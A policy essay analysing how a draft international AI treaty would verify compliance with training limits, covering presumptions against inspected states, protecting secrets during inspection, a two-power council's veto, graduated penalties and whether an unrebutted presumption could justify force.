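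Better technology can increase the risk that monitoring data exposes sensitive information. Software that detects a prohibited run might also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments from the same data. Records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. A state also has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data with software available in ten years.

A presumption counts unresolved doubt against the inspected state, which gives an honest state more reason to open its records. It also gives a rival a reason to make accusations in order to see inside a laboratory. A state may choose to look guilty rather than reveal a secret. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security arrangements to attack his regime.

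Daley draws this loop from the history of arms control and does not measure how strong it is. The US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests that governments can sometimes escape it. Harack and colleagues say that treaty's checks gave fairly high certainty because governments negotiated carefully for years and focused narrowly on one kind of activity. But missiles are easier to separate from civilian life than AI chips are, and Daley's argument is strongest where the same cluster is used for both commercial and military work.

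Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means keeping the evidence of compliance separate from the secrets around it. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A meter that reports a building's total power twice a second comes fairly close to meeting this standard, but an inspector who reads all the network traffic and promises to forget the irrelevant parts does not.

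Harack and colleagues describe a way to examine more sensitive evidence. Both sides would inspect and guard a data centre in a neutral country. Software would test the accused state's files there, and if the results were unclear, human assessors could look at material that the state had agreed to show them. The assessors would send out only a yes or no for each judgement. Afterwards, the parties could bar them from working for any government or major AI company for some years.

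Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Twenty answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so a rival that chose the questions freely could gradually work out the details of a secret model. The treaty would have to limit the questions to those needed to settle the case. Daley wants experts to test how much information leaks through repeated questions, and admits that nobody has shown that filterability would work against a hostile state.

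### Whether a military data centre could rebut

Article VII of the MIRI draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might find this unfair.

A military data centre could probably use some of the defences. Power readings might show that its chips were mostly idle, or that their power use didn't follow the pattern typical of training. Sharing the readings would reveal when the military's computers were busy, but not what they were calculating. However, if they were running a weapons simulation with a similar power pattern, the readings could make a compliant site appear to be violating the treaty.

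An army would find it much harder to show that it had trained a permitted kind of model. Suppose the model finds submarines in sonar recordings. Someone outside the army would have to examine the recordings and test the model, and even using the neutral data centre would require the army to trust foreign-inspected equipment with both. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts did not consider any civilian AI data centre secure against a serious attack by a capable state. Until that changes, most armies would probably accept a finding of breach rather than hand over the model.

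An army could avoid the problem by making some of its data centres poor at training. Article VII lets the technical body restrict the speed of connections between chips. Harack and colleagues cite calculations that large-scale training might be roughly a hundred times harder if chips were divided into groups of a few dozen and the connections between groups were limited to about one megabit a second. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the army's data. The army could then argue that the chips couldn't have completed the alleged run in the time available.

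This would suit a site that answers soldiers' questions with an existing model, but not a nuclear weapons laboratory, whose simulations need fast connections. A state's failure to rebut the presumption for such a laboratory would be very weak evidence of guilt, so severe treaty penalties for that failure would mainly punish secrecy.

### Five days and a council of two

Scher and colleagues adapted Article XI's deadlines of 36 hours and five days from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. They shortened the time because digital technology moves fast.

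Five days may be enough for a simple defence. If the cluster were ready and the logs were in order, repeating 1 per cent of the alleged six-day run would take 300 chip-days, or three days on a guarded cluster of 100 H100s. It would not be enough time to test thoroughly what a new model can do, so the state's first reply should be an explanation that it can support with evidence later. The model clause for declared runs allows 60 days for that evidence. Meanwhile, the suspect chips would have to stay off.

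If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the case goes to the Executive Council, which can order an inspection if the United States and China both agree. If China accuses Brazil, for example, the Council can order one if the United States agrees. Until Brazil opens the site, officials may watch it and search vehicles leaving it.

If China accuses the United States, the Council can't order an inspection, find a violation or call for sanctions unless the United States agrees. The United States might agree to an inspection to prove its innocence or preserve the treaty, but Article XI doesn't require it to.

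A presumption would have little effect in such a case, because a council that needs consensus can't find against a member that votes no. China would still receive all the technical body's data and could use its own spies. If it remained suspicious, it could do nothing, leave the agreement or act alone under Article XII. Adding members to the Council wouldn't solve this, since each new member would also have a veto.

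Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power lies. No agreement would work without both countries, and neither is likely to join a body that could order it to give up its chips. But the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that powerful states can accept a different default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. This rule has had little testing, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

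Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, finds that challenge inspections are concentrated in institutions with many member states. In agreements where the parties inspect each other directly, inspectors tend to examine particular items closely and have less access to whole areas. A council of two has to make challenge inspections work in what is almost a two-state agreement.

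One compromise would be to have different bodies decide the facts and the penalties. A panel of experts from uninvolved countries could decide by majority whether the state had rebutted the presumption, and publish its conclusion without the secret evidence. The Council would still decide on penalties by consensus. The United States could then veto sanctions against itself, but not a finding that it had failed to rebut the presumption. Both powers might reject even this, though they would be conceding much less than if they gave up the veto.

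### Matching the response to the evidence

If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. The article doesn't require stronger evidence for the harsher measures. Daley also wants a range of responses, from extra inspections to suspending mutual market access, and stresses that they must come early. If monitors detect a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, other states find out too late for the detection to serve as a warning.

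A treaty could connect each response to what the accuser has established:

| Response | What should justify it | Harm if the state is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The trigger | Staff time |
| Inspection | The trigger and an inadequate reply | Some loss of secrecy |
| Suspension of the suspect work | A serious possibility that a prohibited run is continuing | Delay, which compensation can partly cover |
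| Sanctions | A finding that a breach is likely, based on more than the state's failure to explain | Lost trade and possibly a broken treaty |
| Force | Strong independent evidence of a dangerous project that nothing else can stop in time | Deaths and possibly war |

If a state cannot rebut the presumption, that would be enough to justify an inspection and a short suspension. The suspension should cover only the chips in question and end after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the panel renews it. If inspectors find nothing, the work resumes.

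When deciding on sanctions, the panel should consider why the rebuttal failed. A state that refused every form of access, even inspection by neutral assessors who would report only yes or no, has given more reason for suspicion than one whose meter broke. The refusal alone could justify a modest penalty, such as a halt to new chip deliveries. Broader sanctions should require other evidence of a prohibited run, such as an engineer's testimony or a copy of the model.

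A state determined to cheat could use each step of this process to gain time. It could answer on the fifth day, argue about the inspectors and finish training the model while the panel deliberated. The early suspension is therefore essential. If the state won't switch the chips off or let anyone verify that they are off, the panel could move to the next step within hours.

### Whether a presumption can justify force

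Under Article XII, a state needs "credible evidence" that a prohibited superintelligence project is under way or about to begin before it takes protective action, such as a cyberattack or a military strike on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft doesn't define "credible evidence", so a government might claim that an unrebutted presumption is enough.

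One reason to allow action without direct proof is that such proof is hard to get when the accused state can refuse to let inspectors in. If refusing could never count against it, a government building something catastrophic would have every reason to refuse. By the time a spy or a defector supplied proof, copies of the model might be stored in several secret locations. People who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone would rather act on a strong suspicion than wait for proof.

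Supporters can also point to the other limits in Article XII. The attacker must use only necessary and proportionate force, and must publicly identify its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. On this view, even if "credible evidence" were read generously, a state would still have to meet these other requirements.

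But those limits are weaker than they look, because the attacker applies them first and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. If the attacker is the United States or China, it can block a finding that it acted wrongly. The draft also asks members not to regard a measured protective action as a provocation, but a nuclear-armed state whose data centre has just been attacked might ignore that request.

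Citing the presumption as a reason to attack also faces a legal objection, because under California's Evidence Code a presumption is not evidence. The gap in the records and a refusal to explain it are both evidence, but the presumption adds no information about what the chips did. A government that cited all three as separate reasons to attack would be counting the same doubt more than once.

The doubt grows if one assumption follows another. In the earlier invented example, 47 per cent of the findings left after rebuttal were correct. Suppose that one in five of those real breaches aimed at superintelligence, and that half of these projects were still running or about to restart. The chance that a given finding met the conditions of Article XII would be

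0.47 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. Article II of the draft hides part of this uncertainty by assuming the aim of any unauthorised run that breaks the limits. A finding about last month's computing also doesn't establish that anyone is still doing it.

The draft's legal basis is also a difficulty, because Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Missing computer records fall far short of an armed attack on any reading of Article 51, although governments and lawyers have long disagreed about how early a threatened state may strike.

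Scher and colleagues list Operation Desert Fox, the four-day American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, among their precedents for protective action. Weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing began, and during their long absence outsiders knew less about the country's weapons. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy the logs and end the inspections that might have settled the question.

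The arguments against are stronger, mainly because a treaty can respond to doubt without using force. Inspectors can demand that the chips stay off while the investigation continues. If the state refuses, its refusal is new evidence about what it is doing now, which other governments can consider alongside independent intelligence. Someone who thinks a single missed run could end humanity may still find this too slow, and no treaty wording will remove that disagreement.

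The drafters could at least state in Article XII that no presumption under the treaty counts as credible evidence, although the facts behind it may. A government proposing an attack would then have to show why it believes that a dangerous project exists and is still under way, and could not rely on the accused state's failure to clear itself.
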